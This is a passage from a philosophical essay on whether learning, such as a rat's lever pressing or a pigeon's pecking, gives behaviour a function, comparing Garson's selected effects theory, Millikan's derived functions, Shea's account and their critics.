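Most of the rest of Kingsbury's argument is about Papineau's claim about beliefs, and much of it could be true without affecting what he says about rats and pigeons. She starts with his example of a child learning the word "blue". The child says the word while pointing at various things, adults respond warmly when the thing is blue, and the belief behind the successful attempts becomes fixed. Kingsbury argues that this can't be the belief that the thing is blue, because infants can already tell colours apart at four months, long before they can say anything for adults to reward. She concludes that it must be the belief that "blue" means blue. She then objects that children don't learn words by conditioning, which she takes Noam Chomsky to have shown in his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. Parents often give this kind of feedback, but children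 learn their first words perfectly well without it.

That is a serious problem for Papineau, because Kingsbury finds no other example in his work of human learning by selection. But it doesn't show that feedback never helps a child who gets it, and it certainly doesn't show that food fails to select a pigeon's pecks.

Many beliefs don't seem to be products of trial and error. Someone reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France, and believes it. The reader may forget some things, such as the typeface and the colour of the print, but these never competed with the belief. Nor did the reader first try out the belief that London is the capital of France. There is often no reward either, since people pick up plenty of information that never does them any good. Kingsbury allows that people may be built to enjoy acquiring beliefs, which would supply a reward of sorts, but there would still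 be no competing beliefs to select between. Garson accepts that animals also learn in other ways, such as by watching one another, and claims only that trial and error gives functions when it happens. That is enough to cover the lever press, but it doesn't help someone who wants learning by selection to account for beliefs in general.

Papineau's idea could survive in another form if selection worked on concepts, and beliefs got their functions from the concepts that make them up. Kingsbury objects, first, that it is hard to say what multiplies. On the theory of concepts that the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini calls selectional, infants start with a large stock of specific dispositions, and experience fixes some of them in place. That process weeds out dispositions, but none reproduces. The second objection is that infants acquire many concepts before they can do much with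 them, so it isn't obvious what the reward would be, though Kingsbury speculates that they might get pleasure from sorting the world more finely.

Her other objection is that functions don't add up in the way that meanings do. In a can opener, the handle is for turning a cog, the cog is for turning a blade, and the blade is for cutting the lid. If these parts came from other devices and fell together by accident, the result would open cans and each part would still have its own function, but the whole thing wouldn't be for anything. In the same way, the concepts of snow and whiteness could each have a function without giving one to the belief that snow is white. This seems right, but beliefs don't usually come together by accident. A mechanism in the brain puts them together, and if it has a function, beliefs may get functions from it. This is Millikan's explanation, which Kingsbury suggests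 as an alternative to Papineau's. Kingsbury also leaves open the possibility that beliefs get their content from their concepts without having functions of their own. The objection doesn't affect the rat, because reward follows the press as a whole, so the press's function doesn't have to be built up from the functions of reaching and pushing.

### Is one press a copy of another?

The objection that matters for the rat comes from Kingsbury's most favourable example of human learning, in which a gardener learns over five years how to grow good tomatoes. She begins with two hypotheses, that variety A will thrive in the garden's soil as it is and that variety B will. B does badly and she gives up on it. A does better, so she tries out two modified hypotheses, that it will thrive in more acidic soil and that it will thrive in less acidic soil. The plants in the more acidic soil improve, and she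 modifies that hypothesis again to include added nutrients. This time the tomatoes are good year after year, and the hypothesis becomes a belief.

Kingsbury designed the example to resemble selection as closely as possible, with variants, tests and lines of descent, but the last hypothesis still doesn't fit her definition, which requires reproduction. A hypothesis reproduces here by giving rise to modified versions of itself. The last one passes every test, so it survives but has no descendants. One possible answer is that selection produced the belief and doesn't have to maintain it. But the hypothesis had to pass several tests before it became a belief, and it wasn't reproducing during that time either.

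Perhaps the plantings are what multiply. Each spring the gardener plants variety A in treated soil again, and these plantings continue after the rival hypotheses have disappeared. But last year's planting doesn't seem to cause this year's, because the gardener's lasting belief about tomatoes causes both. Similarly, when bone marrow produces one red blood cell and later another, the second isn't descended from the first just because the same marrow made it. Kingsbury notes that the pigeon has the same problem, unless nothing inside it causes it to peck. Two pecks, or two lever presses, would be separate products of one lasting brain state, and selection would have no line of descent to work on.

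Kingsbury herself offers a reply, which she credits to the philosopher Kim Sterelny. A mother's heart doesn't directly produce her daughter's heart, and one could describe the two hearts as effects of a common cause. But hearts are the standard example of things with functions, and if they don't form a lineage then nothing does. So having a common cause doesn't by itself rule out descent. Kingsbury concludes that, until someone defines descent more precisely, trial and error may sometimes be selection.

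I find this reply only half convincing. It shows that things can belong to one lineage without one directly making the next. But the lineage of hearts still depends on copying, because the daughter's DNA is partly a copy of her mother's. The pigeon has one brain, which changes a little after each reward, and it isn't clear that anything in it has been copied.

A better reply may lie in the difference between the pigeon and the bone marrow. A red blood cell that leaves the marrow generally has little effect on what later cells will be like, whereas a peck that brings food changes the state that will produce the next peck. So the earlier peck is one of the causes of the later one, as Kingsbury's second condition requires. If the earlier peck had missed the button, there would have been no food, and the pigeon would have been less likely to aim at the button again, which is roughly what the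 third condition requires.

Meeting the conditions doesn't settle the matter, since last week's food met them too. In both cases an earlier event leads to a later one by way of a meal. But if the experimenter had rewarded scratching instead, the pigeon would have gone on to scratch, so what it does later depends systematically on which behaviour earned the food. Last week's food has no such influence, because the energy from a plate of beans is as good for getting potatoes as for getting more beans. Kingsbury quotes Godfrey-Smith, commenting on Hull and colleagues' article, as saying that selection needs only "a systematic correlation between parent and offspring". Pecks seem to meet that standard, while meals don't.

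It is still hard to say which peck is the parent. After a hundred rewarded pecks, the pigeon would peck again even if any one of them had not happened. Millikan's definition allows for this to some extent, since it says a thing may be a reproduction of some earlier "item or items". Her 1984 book also has a broad notion of ancestry that could deal with the common cause directly. In the text Christie and colleagues quote, an earlier member of a family can be an ancestor of a later one if the same producer made both and the later one resembles the earlier in accordance with the producer's function. If the pigeon's brain has the function of repeating what has worked, then earlier pecks are ancestors of later ones.

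But by the same rule, earlier red blood cells would apparently be ancestors of later ones from the same marrow, which Kingsbury denies. The function of the peck would also depend on the function of the mechanism that learns, and therefore on the pigeon's evolution, whereas the original claim was that reward could give a behaviour a function in its own right. Garson suspects that it is a mistake to talk of behaviour being copied at all. He thinks trial and error is arguably better described as a process in which an animal keeps one disposition and loses others. In that case, the lever press can have a direct function only if being kept is enough to give it one.

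## The view that being retained is enough

On Garson's generalized selected effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused either its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. In differential reproduction, some items leave more copies than their rivals because of what they do. In differential retention, what they do makes them last longer than their rivals, and nothing copies them. In Garson's example, an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one. The disposition to cry piercingly is retained over the softer one because it brings the father, so bringing the father is its function, whether or not one cry is a copy of another.

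Garson calls the copying requirement unprincipled because its defenders have assumed it without argument. His argument from parity requires only that an effect explain why something is there, which can include explaining why it is still there. Philosophers who wanted to include learned behaviour have had to broaden the idea of copying, but Garson would rather drop the requirement.

A 2019 paper by Garson and Papineau, *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, gives an example of how far the idea of reproduction would have to stretch. Suppose that a synapse, a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, brings its neuron nourishment, which allows the neuron to grow more synapses. Garson and Papineau compare the first synapse to a child who gives her mother so much joy that the mother has a second. The first child is a cause of the second but not its parent, and in the same way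 the later synapses are not offspring of the first. Nor is there any reason to expect the later synapses to resemble the successful one more than they resemble its failed rivals.

### One eye closed, or both

Garson's main example of retention comes from the developing brain. Several neurons often connect to the same target cell, and some of their synapses are more active than others. One synapse stays, which causes the rest to disappear. In newborn rats, for instance, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does.

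The idea that synapses compete goes back to Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel's experiments on kittens in the 1960s. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) describes these experiments. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. Wiesel and Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for the first few months of life, then recorded from single cells in the visual cortex. The vast majority responded only to the eye that had been open. Uncovering the other eye did not restore the lost responses.

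The closed eye loses its connections only if the other eye is open, so activity from the open eye must somehow drive them out. Kittens reared in the dark, which see nothing with either eye, keep largely the normal proportion of cells that respond to both eyes. If connections were lost simply because they carried no signals, these kittens should lose the connections from both eyes.

Antonini and Stryker found in 1993 that within a week of closing one of a kitten's eyes, the fibres carrying that eye's signals to the cortex had become shorter and less branched. The open eye's fibres grew longer and more branched than in a normal kitten, so the brain was building new connections as well as removing old ones. The synapses may be competing for a growth factor that the target cell makes in limited amounts. When experimenters supplied extra growth factor, the inputs from the two eyes did not separate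 into their usual territories, and when they removed it, the inputs from both eyes decayed. Alternatively, the incoming neurons may harm one another directly.

Garson concludes that the surviving synapse has gained a new function, which is to carry visual information to the rest of the brain. This goes slightly beyond what the experiments support. The open eye's synapses survived because they were active. The kitten did see better as a result, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the synapses survived for that reason. They may have been selected for driving the target cell, with better sight as a side effect. By contrast, a rat presses a lever again because pressing it brought food.

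### The rat with red and blue objects

Garson and Papineau add this kind of feedback in an imaginary case. A rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. At first the rat tries both kinds of object. It gets food when the synapse from the red-responding neuron is active and nothing when the synapse from the blue-responding neuron is active, so the first synapse survives and the second disappears.

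The first synapse now has the function of causing the rat to feed, because the synapse survived because it did this. The relevant population is just the two synapses. Garson and Papineau chose such a small case for clarity, and they think the same reasoning applies to long chains of synapses, or to whole groups that the brain strengthens over other groups. The function can be entirely new, since the rat's ancestors need never have encountered these objects.

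They cite research on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use as a signal, as evidence that brains work in roughly this way. In 1954 Olds and Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains with electricity. In 2011 Witten and colleagues showed that stimulating dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain was enough to produce this behaviour. On a widely accepted hypothesis, a burst of firing in these neurons signals that an animal got more reward than it expected. Schultz and Dickinson suggested in 2000 that the burst reaches many synapses at once but favours those that were active at the time. These synapses probably run from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a deeper region that helps to control behaviour.

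This is good evidence that reward strengthens some synapses more than others. Synapse selection also requires that strengthening one synapse affect the chances of another. In 2012 Garson said that the cellular mechanisms were too poorly understood to tell whether this happens. In 2019 Garson and Papineau still described the link between dopamine bursts and reinforcement as less clearly understood than the bursts themselves, and called their account of it plausible. Neuroscientists have continued to debate what exactly the bursts signal, but that matters less here, because the bursts could strengthen one synapse without affecting its neighbours whatever they signal.

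For Garson, the function of lever pressing doesn't depend on this. He holds that a behaviour gets a function if reward strengthens it over another, even if none of the underlying synaptic changes involves competition. In that case the competition is between the rat's dispositions to press, sniff and groom, since a rat has limited time and can't easily groom while it is pressing.

### Strengthening without rivals

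A connection in the brain can also grow stronger without competing with others. According to Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them changes so that the first becomes more likely to fire the second. If a dog keeps hearing a bell just before its food arrives, the neurons that respond to the bell may become connected to those that respond to food. They would connect because they were active together, regardless of what the connection then does for the dog.

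On Garson's theory, Hebb's rule alone does not give a connection between neurons a new function. He imagines two pairs of neurons. The connection grows stronger in the pair that often fires together and weaker in the other. The stronger connection was not selected over the weaker one, because neither pair affects the other, any more than if they were in different people's brains. If strengthening through use were enough, the theory would also face the leaking hose problem again. Activity in the brain often makes the same activity more likely later, so almost anything a group of neurons did together would become its function, including an epileptic seizure.

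As a result, two connections could be equally useful to an animal, but only one that had displaced a rival would have this kind of function. Nobody knows how common each process is. Purves and colleagues objected in 1996 that the number of synapses in the human brain rises between birth and puberty, whereas it should fall if the brain were simply pruning an initial surplus. Garson replies that growth and pruning can alternate, so the total can rise while synapses keep competing. Garson and Papineau still think the dog's new connection has a derived function, which comes from the evolved mechanism that formed it.

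### Rocks on a beach

Kingsbury's example of rocks is a reason to require copying after all. Hard rocks last because they resist erosion, so they are retained because of what they do, but a rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Without that requirement, Garson needs another way to exclude rocks.

He and Papineau have two replies. The main one is that the rocks are not a population, meaning a collection whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or leaving copies. A rock on the beach wears away at the same rate whatever happens to the others, whereas in the kitten's brain the synapses from one eye affect whether those from the other eye last.

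They also point out that the sorting of rocks isn't cumulative. Natural selection built eyes by adding improvements to earlier improvements, but a rock that survives because it is hard isn't then selected for some other trait. Neurons that survive one round of competition sometimes enter another. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that establishes itself in the brain can grow new branches and connect to new partners, which could lead to further competition.

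This second reply can't exclude the rocks on its own, because some functions don't seem to need cumulative selection. In Manchester, dark peppered moths went from a small fraction of the population in the 1840s to more than 90% by the 1890s, largely because of industrial pollution. Selection changed a single simple trait, yet many people would say that the dark wings have the function of camouflage. Garson and Papineau accept this, and also want to attribute a function to the synapse that outcompetes others for a rat's muscle fibre, though its neuron doesn't typically go on to make new connections. So excluding the rocks has to depend mostly on the population condition.

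Karen Neander suggested a harder case to Garson, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the waves rub them together. The hard rocks then help to wear down the soft ones, so the rocks do affect one another's chances of lasting. Garson at first replied that a real population needs a high degree of "linkage", an idea he took from John Matthewson. Linkage is the number of pairs of members that affect each other, divided by the number of possible pairs. In Garson's example of ten rocks in a flat triangular stack, with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours, so the linkage is 0.4. When several synapses compete for one muscle fibre, each affects all the others, so the linkage is close to 1.

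This reply depends on the number and arrangement of the rocks. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, points out that if three rocks all touch one another, their linkage is 1. Brandon Conley imagines a machine that shakes rocks in a container until the soft ones turn to dust, and Peter Schulte imagines rocks colliding as they roll down a mountain. Bourrat's example in *Function, persistence, and selection* (2021) requires only stones small enough for each wave to pick up and mix. In all these cases, the rocks are as connected as anyone could require.

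### Why not give rocks functions?

Bourrat's own solution is to accept that the rocks have functions, though very weak and uninteresting ones. He argues that selection doesn't require the members of a population to interact. Richard Lewontin, for example, described two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. One strain divides faster and becomes a larger share of the total, though neither affects the other. Biologists would normally call this natural selection, and the simplest mathematical models of selection leave out interactions too. Bourrat finds selection interesting because it can build complex adaptations. This ability is a matter of degree, so hearts would have functions to a high degree and rocks to a very low one.

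Garson has two answers. The first is that a theory of function should broadly fit the cases in which biologists say that something has a function, as a theory of water should fit what scientists call water. Biologists attribute functions to hearts and the V-formations of flying birds, but not to rocks or hurricanes. The second is that populations should depend on interaction because whether two wolves affect each other's chances does not depend on anyone's choice. An ecologist can choose to study the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America. If functions depended on that choice, they would depend partly on people's interests, and selected effects theorists want them to be facts about the world.

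This is a reasonable motive for the condition, but the condition also rules out functions that a traditional selected effects theorist could accept. Lewontin's bacteria are in one test tube, yet they aren't a population by Garson's standard, as he acknowledged in 2012. Whatever makes the faster strain divide faster therefore gets no function from that strain's success over the slower one. Garson presents his theory as keeping every function that the traditional theory recognises and adding more, but this isn't quite true if the traditional theory has no such condition.

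He replies that the traditional theory needs the condition too. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, though a crystal that fails to split has not malfunctioned. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so smoothness spreads, but nobody would say that this gives it a function. The reply is a good one against anyone who thinks that copying alone solves the problem, but both theories still need a workable definition of "population".

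### The 2024 definition

*Functions and Populations* (2024) offers a new one, based on Schulte's suggestion that the members of a population must compete. For Schulte, one individual competes with another when it lowers the other's chances by doing what raises its own. A mouse competes with another when it beats it to a food pellet, but not when it falls off a ledge and lands on it. Hard rocks don't compete with soft ones either, since they gain nothing by grinding them down and wear themselves away too.

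Garson finds this close to right but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms the others through what it does to survive, but it isn't competing with them. He thinks the definition needs something to compete over. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, because animals can help one another reach the water as well as keep one another from it. On the new definition, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that, by using a common resource, affect one another's ability to use it and thereby one another's chances of lasting or reproducing.

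This excludes the rocks, which do not draw on any common resource, but it may not exclude everything it should. When ice cream sits in a freezer, its large ice crystals grow over time and its small ones vanish, because water from the small crystals refreezes onto the large ones. The crystals are of the same type and share a limited supply of water, and the large ones last because they take it up. Taking up water therefore seems to be a function of a large ice crystal under the new definition. Garson could reply, as he said in 2012, that a theory of biological function can be limited to biological systems. But that would also exclude every trained computer system, whatever its history.

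The definition may also exclude some cases it should include. If developing neurons compete by harming one another directly, as one hypothesis holds, they are more like the grinding rocks than like mice competing for a pellet. Garson would have to say they are still competing for something, such as space on the target cell.

Another problem is where a population ends. Roloff had already asked why the population in Garson's examples should be just two synapses or neurons. An animal's neurons survive only if the animal does, so they compete indirectly with the neurons of every animal that wants the same food. Appealing to a shared resource doesn't obviously help, because two hungry rats' neurons ultimately depend on the same pellet. Garson can say that two synapses on one target cell affect each other far more directly, and he accepts that populations have somewhat vague edges. That is probably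 enough for synapses, but it means we have to judge which interactions matter before we can decide what has a function.

The words "of the same type" are also a problem. Garson needs them because different species, such as crabs and birds on a tidal shore, can compete for the same food without being one population. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that if the clause excludes such cases by stipulation, it is as arbitrary as the copying requirement, but if Garson interprets it in a more principled way, competition between species gives functions after all. The paper recommends limiting the theory to "selection for service". Taken at face value, that would allow a function for a synapse that helps to feed a rat but not for a rock or an ice crystal, because neither serves anything by lasting.

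### Persistence functions

Even if Garson can define populations well enough, Roloff doubts that the functions that come from retention, which he calls "persistence functions", belong with the ordinary kind. He objects that they explain less than ordinary functions do, and explain something different. He doesn't claim that they are incoherent, and he shows how to adapt Millikan's definition to them by letting earlier stages of one lasting thing play the role of ancestors.

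Natural selection involves copying, which lets a trait spread. If items only last or disappear, a trait can become more common in a population only because the population shrinks. Selection by retention also keeps or removes a whole individual, with nearly all its properties, so it explains why this individual is still here, whereas natural selection explains why individuals of a certain kind have one trait and not another. Roloff concludes that persistence functions are at best borderline cases.

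This is a fair description of the two synapses, one of which survives the other, but it fits the lever press less well. As a rat learns, pressing goes from rare to frequent, so its share of the rat's behaviour doesn't grow merely because something else has gone. The food also explains why the rat presses when it could be doing something else, which is much like explaining why zebras have stripes and not plain coats. Roloff's adapted definition requires a correlation between a character and its effect, and two synapses provide very little correlation. A rat that presses hundreds of times provides much more, because it gets food when it presses and none when it grooms.

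But the same facts are a problem for Garson's view. A trained rat keeps its disposition to groom, though it grooms less often when food is available. Even after extinction, some trace of the pressing remains. So if retention means that one disposition lasts and its rivals disappear, hardly anything that happens in the chamber counts as retention. Garson must count a disposition as retained when it becomes stronger relative to its rivals, and he does sometimes describe reward that way. But becoming stronger is more like growth than survival or reproduction. Roloff discusses growth in crystals and leaves open whether growth can make a trait more common in a population.

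Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory allows a single trait to have conflicting functions. An antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also, through selection during one person's life, the function of attacking healthy tissue. Garson accepts this result and finds it interesting. He adds that the traditional theory has the same consequence, because natural selection can favour a trait within groups and oppose it between them, as may happen with sexual aggression in insects called water striders. His answer seems good enough, though it means that we may have to specify a selection process when we say what a trait is for.

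### Shea's alternative

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also lets learning give functions, but without requiring a population of rivals. Shea's account of functions is meant to help explain what brain states represent. On this account, an outcome is a function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and circumstances, and some process must have stabilised its production because of the outcome's consequences. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback. An outcome can also stabilise itself by helping an individual organism to survive and so keep producing it. Deliberate design can take the place of these processes.

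The trained rat meets both conditions. It reaches the lever from different parts of the chamber and can adjust its movements if something is in the way, and the pellets have stabilised this behaviour. It doesn't matter whether one press is a copy of another, or whether strengthening one synapse weakened its neighbours. The rocks fail the first condition, because a hard rock doesn't reach the same result by different means when circumstances change. The dog's association between bell and food doesn't qualify through feedback, since none of its effects helped to form it, but it could qualify later by helping the dog to survive.

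Shea's list of processes needs some defence, because someone could ask why it contains these and no others. He answers that in living things these processes tend to occur together and to stabilise outcomes that the organism also produces robustly, so grouping them is useful for explanation. His account isn't meant to replace a general theory of biological function. Zebra stripes may deter flies without adjusting to anything, and Shea can leave the question of what stripes are for to biologists and other philosophers.

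On both Shea's theory and Garson's, feedback can give a behaviour a function even if natural selection did not shape the animal to learn from it. Even if a duplicate of the trained rat came into existence by accident, its pressing could acquire a function once the pellets had begun to sustain it.

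## The view that learned behaviour takes its function from the mechanism that learns

Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food. If natural selection gave the rat's learning mechanism the function of producing behaviour that gets food, then the pressing may have the function of getting food, because the mechanism performs its own function by producing such behaviour. On this view, the pressing can have that function even if no press is a copy of another and pressing hasn't outlasted any rival behaviour. But unlike Garson's and Shea's views, this one gives no function to the pressing of an accidental duplicate of the rat, even if pellets sustain it for years, because the duplicate's learning mechanism didn't evolve.

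Millikan holds that learned behaviour takes its function from the mechanism that learns. Her 1989 definition of proper functions covers both direct functions, which copies get from what earlier copies did, and derived functions. A thing has a derived proper function if it was produced by a device whose own function, in its circumstances, was to bring about some effect, and which normally does so by producing things like this one. The effect is then also a function of the product. The product doesn't have to resemble anything that existed before, or exist because of anything it has done itself.

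### The chameleon

Suppose a chameleon settles on a leaf that is a shade of yellow none of its ancestors ever encountered, and its skin turns the same shade. The colour seems to be for hiding the chameleon, but natural selection can't have favoured a shade that had never occurred.

Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, starts from the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to produce whatever colour matches the thing the chameleon is sitting on, rather than any particular colour. She calls this a relational function, because it consists in making one thing stand in a certain relation to another. It is also an ordinary direct function. Chameleons still have the mechanism because it matched their ancestors' skins to their backgrounds, so that predators overlooked them.

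On the yellow leaf, the mechanism has the more specific job of turning the skin this shade of yellow. Millikan calls this an adapted function, meaning what a relational function amounts to in particular circumstances. ("Adapted" here doesn't refer to adaptation by natural selection.) The mechanism has this job only while the chameleon stays on the leaf. The yellow skin has the derived function of hiding the chameleon against the leaf. If the skin turns a muddy green instead, it still has the function of hiding the chameleon, though it can't perform it.

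Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains that a product inherits only the functions its producer performs by making it. A chameleon's pigment mechanism hides the animal by colouring its skin, so the colour inherits the function of hiding it. If the mechanism had a separate function that didn't depend on the colour, the colour wouldn't inherit it. Roloff also mentions that chameleons may change colour partly, or even mainly, to signal to one another, but the same reasoning would apply.

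It is debatable whether hiding a chameleon against this yellow is a new function. Millikan thinks we should describe a function as generally as the explanation of how it works allows. Fruit flies that live in great heat for many generations evolve thicker skins, which would protect them equally well from cold. Since the skin works the same way in both cases, she agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober that its function is insulation, not just protection from heat. Similarly, an adding machine that returns 237 one day and 257,000 the next has done the same thing both times, adding the numbers someone put in. Described this way, the chameleon's mechanism has one old function, and turning this particular yellow is part of it.

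### Learning as a relational function

According to Millikan, learning mechanisms also have relational functions. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat, and the function of the mechanism responsible is to dispose the pup to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the mechanism has the adapted function of producing a brain state that makes the pup eat sea urchins, and that state has the derived function of getting the pup to collect and eat them. In a pup whose mother eats abalones, the same mechanism produces a state with a different function.

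The rat's conditioning mechanism plausibly has the function of making the rat repeat whatever has brought it food and other things it needs. In this chamber, pressing the lever brought food, so the mechanism has the adapted function of making this rat press the lever, and the pressing has the derived function of getting food. The mechanism responds to the earlier pellets as the chameleon's mechanism responds to the leaf.

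Millikan's account avoids the main objection to treating reward as selection, that two presses might just be separate products of one lasting brain state, like two red blood cells from the same marrow. On her account, the presses can have a function even if they are. The account also meets the three demands on a theory of function. Making a click isn't a function of the press, because the mechanism isn't for producing clicks. When the dispenser jams, the press still has the function of getting food but fails to perform it. And the function helps explain why the rat presses, though part of the explanation is now that the rat's ancestors did better because they repeated what had fed them.

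Derived functions are most useful where an animal learns without trial and error, as in classical conditioning, when a dog comes to connect a bell with the food that follows it. On Garson's theory, the new connection has no function of its own, so Garson and Papineau use Millikan's account for it. They suggest that the mechanism behind classical conditioning has the function of forming associations that represent whatever regularities exist in the animal's surroundings. Since food follows the bell, the new connection has the derived function of representing that regularity, even though bells did not predict food for the dog's ancestors.

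The same reasoning applies if the dog salivates when the bell rings. The food will come whether it salivates or not, so reward hasn't selected salivating over anything else. But if the learning mechanism evolved because it prepared animals for what was about to happen, then salivating at the bell has the derived function of preparing this dog to eat. When someone rings the bell and brings no food, the salivating fails to perform that function.

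Beliefs can also get functions in this way, including those that people pick up without trial and error. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan argues that the systems that form beliefs have the function of forming true ones. Presumably they have it because true beliefs helped people's ancestors act successfully. Suppose a driver hears from a neighbour that a bridge is closed. The driver's belief would then have the derived function of helping the driver act in ways that suit a closed bridge, such as taking another road. If the neighbour was mistaken, the belief has the same function but can't perform it in the normal way. Millikan expects such failures to be common, and points out that it is not a law of psychology that people's beliefs are true.

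A thing can have a derived function before it has done anything. Roloff gives the example of someone who hears about democracy for the first time. If the mechanism that forms concepts has the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just come across, then the new concept immediately has the function of collecting and storing information about democracies. The function can also be new. A duckling's memory of its mother has the function of helping it recognise her in particular, and Millikan remarks that if the duckling has no older siblings, perhaps nothing has had that function before.

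She also uses the account against the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that most of what human brains now do is a by-product of evolution, not an adaptation. His examples included reading, writing and arithmetic, which are too recent for natural selection to have shaped. Millikan replies that people learn all three through very general mechanisms, such as trial and error, imitation and instruction, so these skills can have derived functions, as the chameleon's colours do.

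That reply is less convincing than the chameleon example. Biologists can define background matching fairly precisely and test whether it protects chameleons from predators. It is much harder to say what the human capacity to learn from instruction evolved to do. If its function is only to help people pick up useful skills, that does not settle what reading is for, and the details have to come from what reading has done for the people who teach and learn it. The account therefore needs a definite claim about what the learning mechanism evolved to do, which nobody has for some kinds of learning.

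### Roloff's defence

For decades, critics have objected that theories like Millikan's can explain how a frog represents flies but not how a person represents microwave ovens or celebrities, which played no part in human evolution. Kingsbury argued in *A proper understanding of Millikan* (2006) that people often misunderstand the theory and that it can account for new mental states. Roloff argues in more detail that the critics have overlooked or underestimated relational functions.

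Garson discusses derived functions in his 2019 book and argues that they are limited, using Millikan's example of the honey bee. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar. One particular dance may have the derived function of sending other bees south-east, even if no bee in its lineage ever danced at that angle. Garson objects that this works only because the dance has features that can vary, such as its angle and speed. Varying them lets a bee indicate new places, but only as locations of nectar, whereas people can think about entirely new kinds of things, such as communism or flatbed scanners.

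Roloff replies that this is a limitation of bee dances, not of derived functions. A dance can only be about nectar because the mechanism that produces dances has a narrow relational function. The mechanism that forms human concepts has a much broader one, so almost anything a person meets can play the role of the leaf. This seems right, and Garson would have difficulty denying it, because he and Papineau wrote in a paper the same year that a dog's brain can come to represent almost any regularity through a derived function.

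Another critic, Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, wants a definition of function with a single clause. Roloff reports Capraru's complaint that Millikan has defined two different things, since direct functions come from a history of selection and derived functions come from the activity of some other device. Roloff answers that both depend on a history of selection, and that derived functions depend on the same history as the direct functions they derive from. If a mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background, and the background is yellow, it thereby has the function of turning the skin yellow. Turning the skin yellow is the adapted function, and to mention it is only to describe the relational function, matching the background, together with the circumstances.

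Roloff concludes from this that every selected effects theory needs derived functions, whether or not it has a name for them, because some things have relational functions and derived functions follow from those. This would be true of Garson's theory too, even though it drops the requirement of copying. If a brain kept some structure because that structure matched one thing to another, the structure would have a relational function and its products would have derived functions.

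The argument is very strong for adapted functions and a little weaker for derived ones. Someone could agree that the pigment mechanism is supposed to hide the chameleon by turning its skin yellow, and still deny that the yellow skin itself has a function. Millikan answers that when a trait works through a series of effects, each stage has the function of producing the next. This is an extra principle, but it is hard to reject, because without it a bee's dance would have no function and only the mechanism that produces dances would have one.

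### Is the route needlessly roundabout?

Garson accepts the distinction between direct and derived functions but objects to how much Millikan relies on it. In a kitten with one eye covered, some synapses survive at the expense of others. Since nothing copies them, Millikan can't say they have direct functions. She has to say that the brain's general capacity to select synapses evolved because it helped animals adapt to their surroundings, and that these synapses have a function because that capacity produced them. Garson calls this "somewhat convoluted". He would rather say that the synapses have a function because of what they did that led to their survival.

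Garson criticises Millikan's theory more sharply in his 2019 book, in passages that Roloff quotes. He says the theory first denies direct functions to anything that doesn't reproduce, then adds another distinction to give such things functions "of a lesser rank". He admits that the two parts together assign functions to the right things, but he thinks the core of the theory should do this by itself.

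Roloff has a good answer to the charge that derived functions are ad hoc. Millikan needs them for chameleons and bees, and would still need them if she dropped the copying requirement. But Garson mainly doubts that the copying requirement is justified, and this answer doesn't show that it is. Roloff accepts this, and says that nothing in his paper is a reason to reject the functions that Garson bases on retention.

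Garson's side can also be accused of needless complication. Natural selection shaped operant conditioning, so whatever an animal learns by it already has a derived function, and a further theory on which reward creates functions within a lifetime seems unnecessary. Garson and Papineau raise this objection themselves. They reply that it doesn't affect their main conclusion, that brains can come to represent things that are new in evolution, because this is true wherever the functions come from. They also see no reason to give natural selection special status. If selection among genes can create functions without relying on any earlier function, selection among synapses should be able to as well. They concede that the point may not be worth disputing, because every familiar mechanism that selects within a lifetime is also a product of evolution, so the two accounts assign the same functions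 in these cases.

Garson and Papineau offer one kind of case in which only their theory would assign a function. Normally dopamine strengthens synapses after a behaviour has brought some biological benefit. Alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and some other drugs cause a large release of dopamine without any such benefit, and so strengthen whatever led the person to take them. They call this a "rogue" selection mechanism, an unintended by-product of the normal one. It seems natural to say that the resulting habit has the function of getting the drug. They conclude that this can't be a derived function, because the evolved mechanism is for repeating behaviour that has brought biological benefits, and drug-taking hasn't brought any.

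Roloff answers that a thing can have a derived function even if its producer was working in abnormal circumstances. Millikan's full definition requires only that the producer made the thing in roughly the normal way. Without this leeway, no false belief could have the function of a belief. In the drug user's brain, dopamine strengthens synapses as it always does, and only the cause of the dopamine is unusual, so the habit does have a derived function. Roloff compares the brain in this case to a coffee machine that has run out of coffee, rather than one that is broken.

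This shows that the habit has some derived function, but not that it has the one Garson and Papineau had in mind. If the conditioning mechanism is for repeating behaviour that brings biological benefits, then the habit inherits the function of bringing such a benefit, and fails to perform it. Roloff could add that the habit also has the nearer function of getting the drug, since Millikan thinks most traits have a series of functions, each leading to the next. On both theories, getting the drug would then be a function of the habit, but only on Millikan's would a habit that reliably got the drug still fail to perform another of its functions.

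### What was rewarded, or what learning is for

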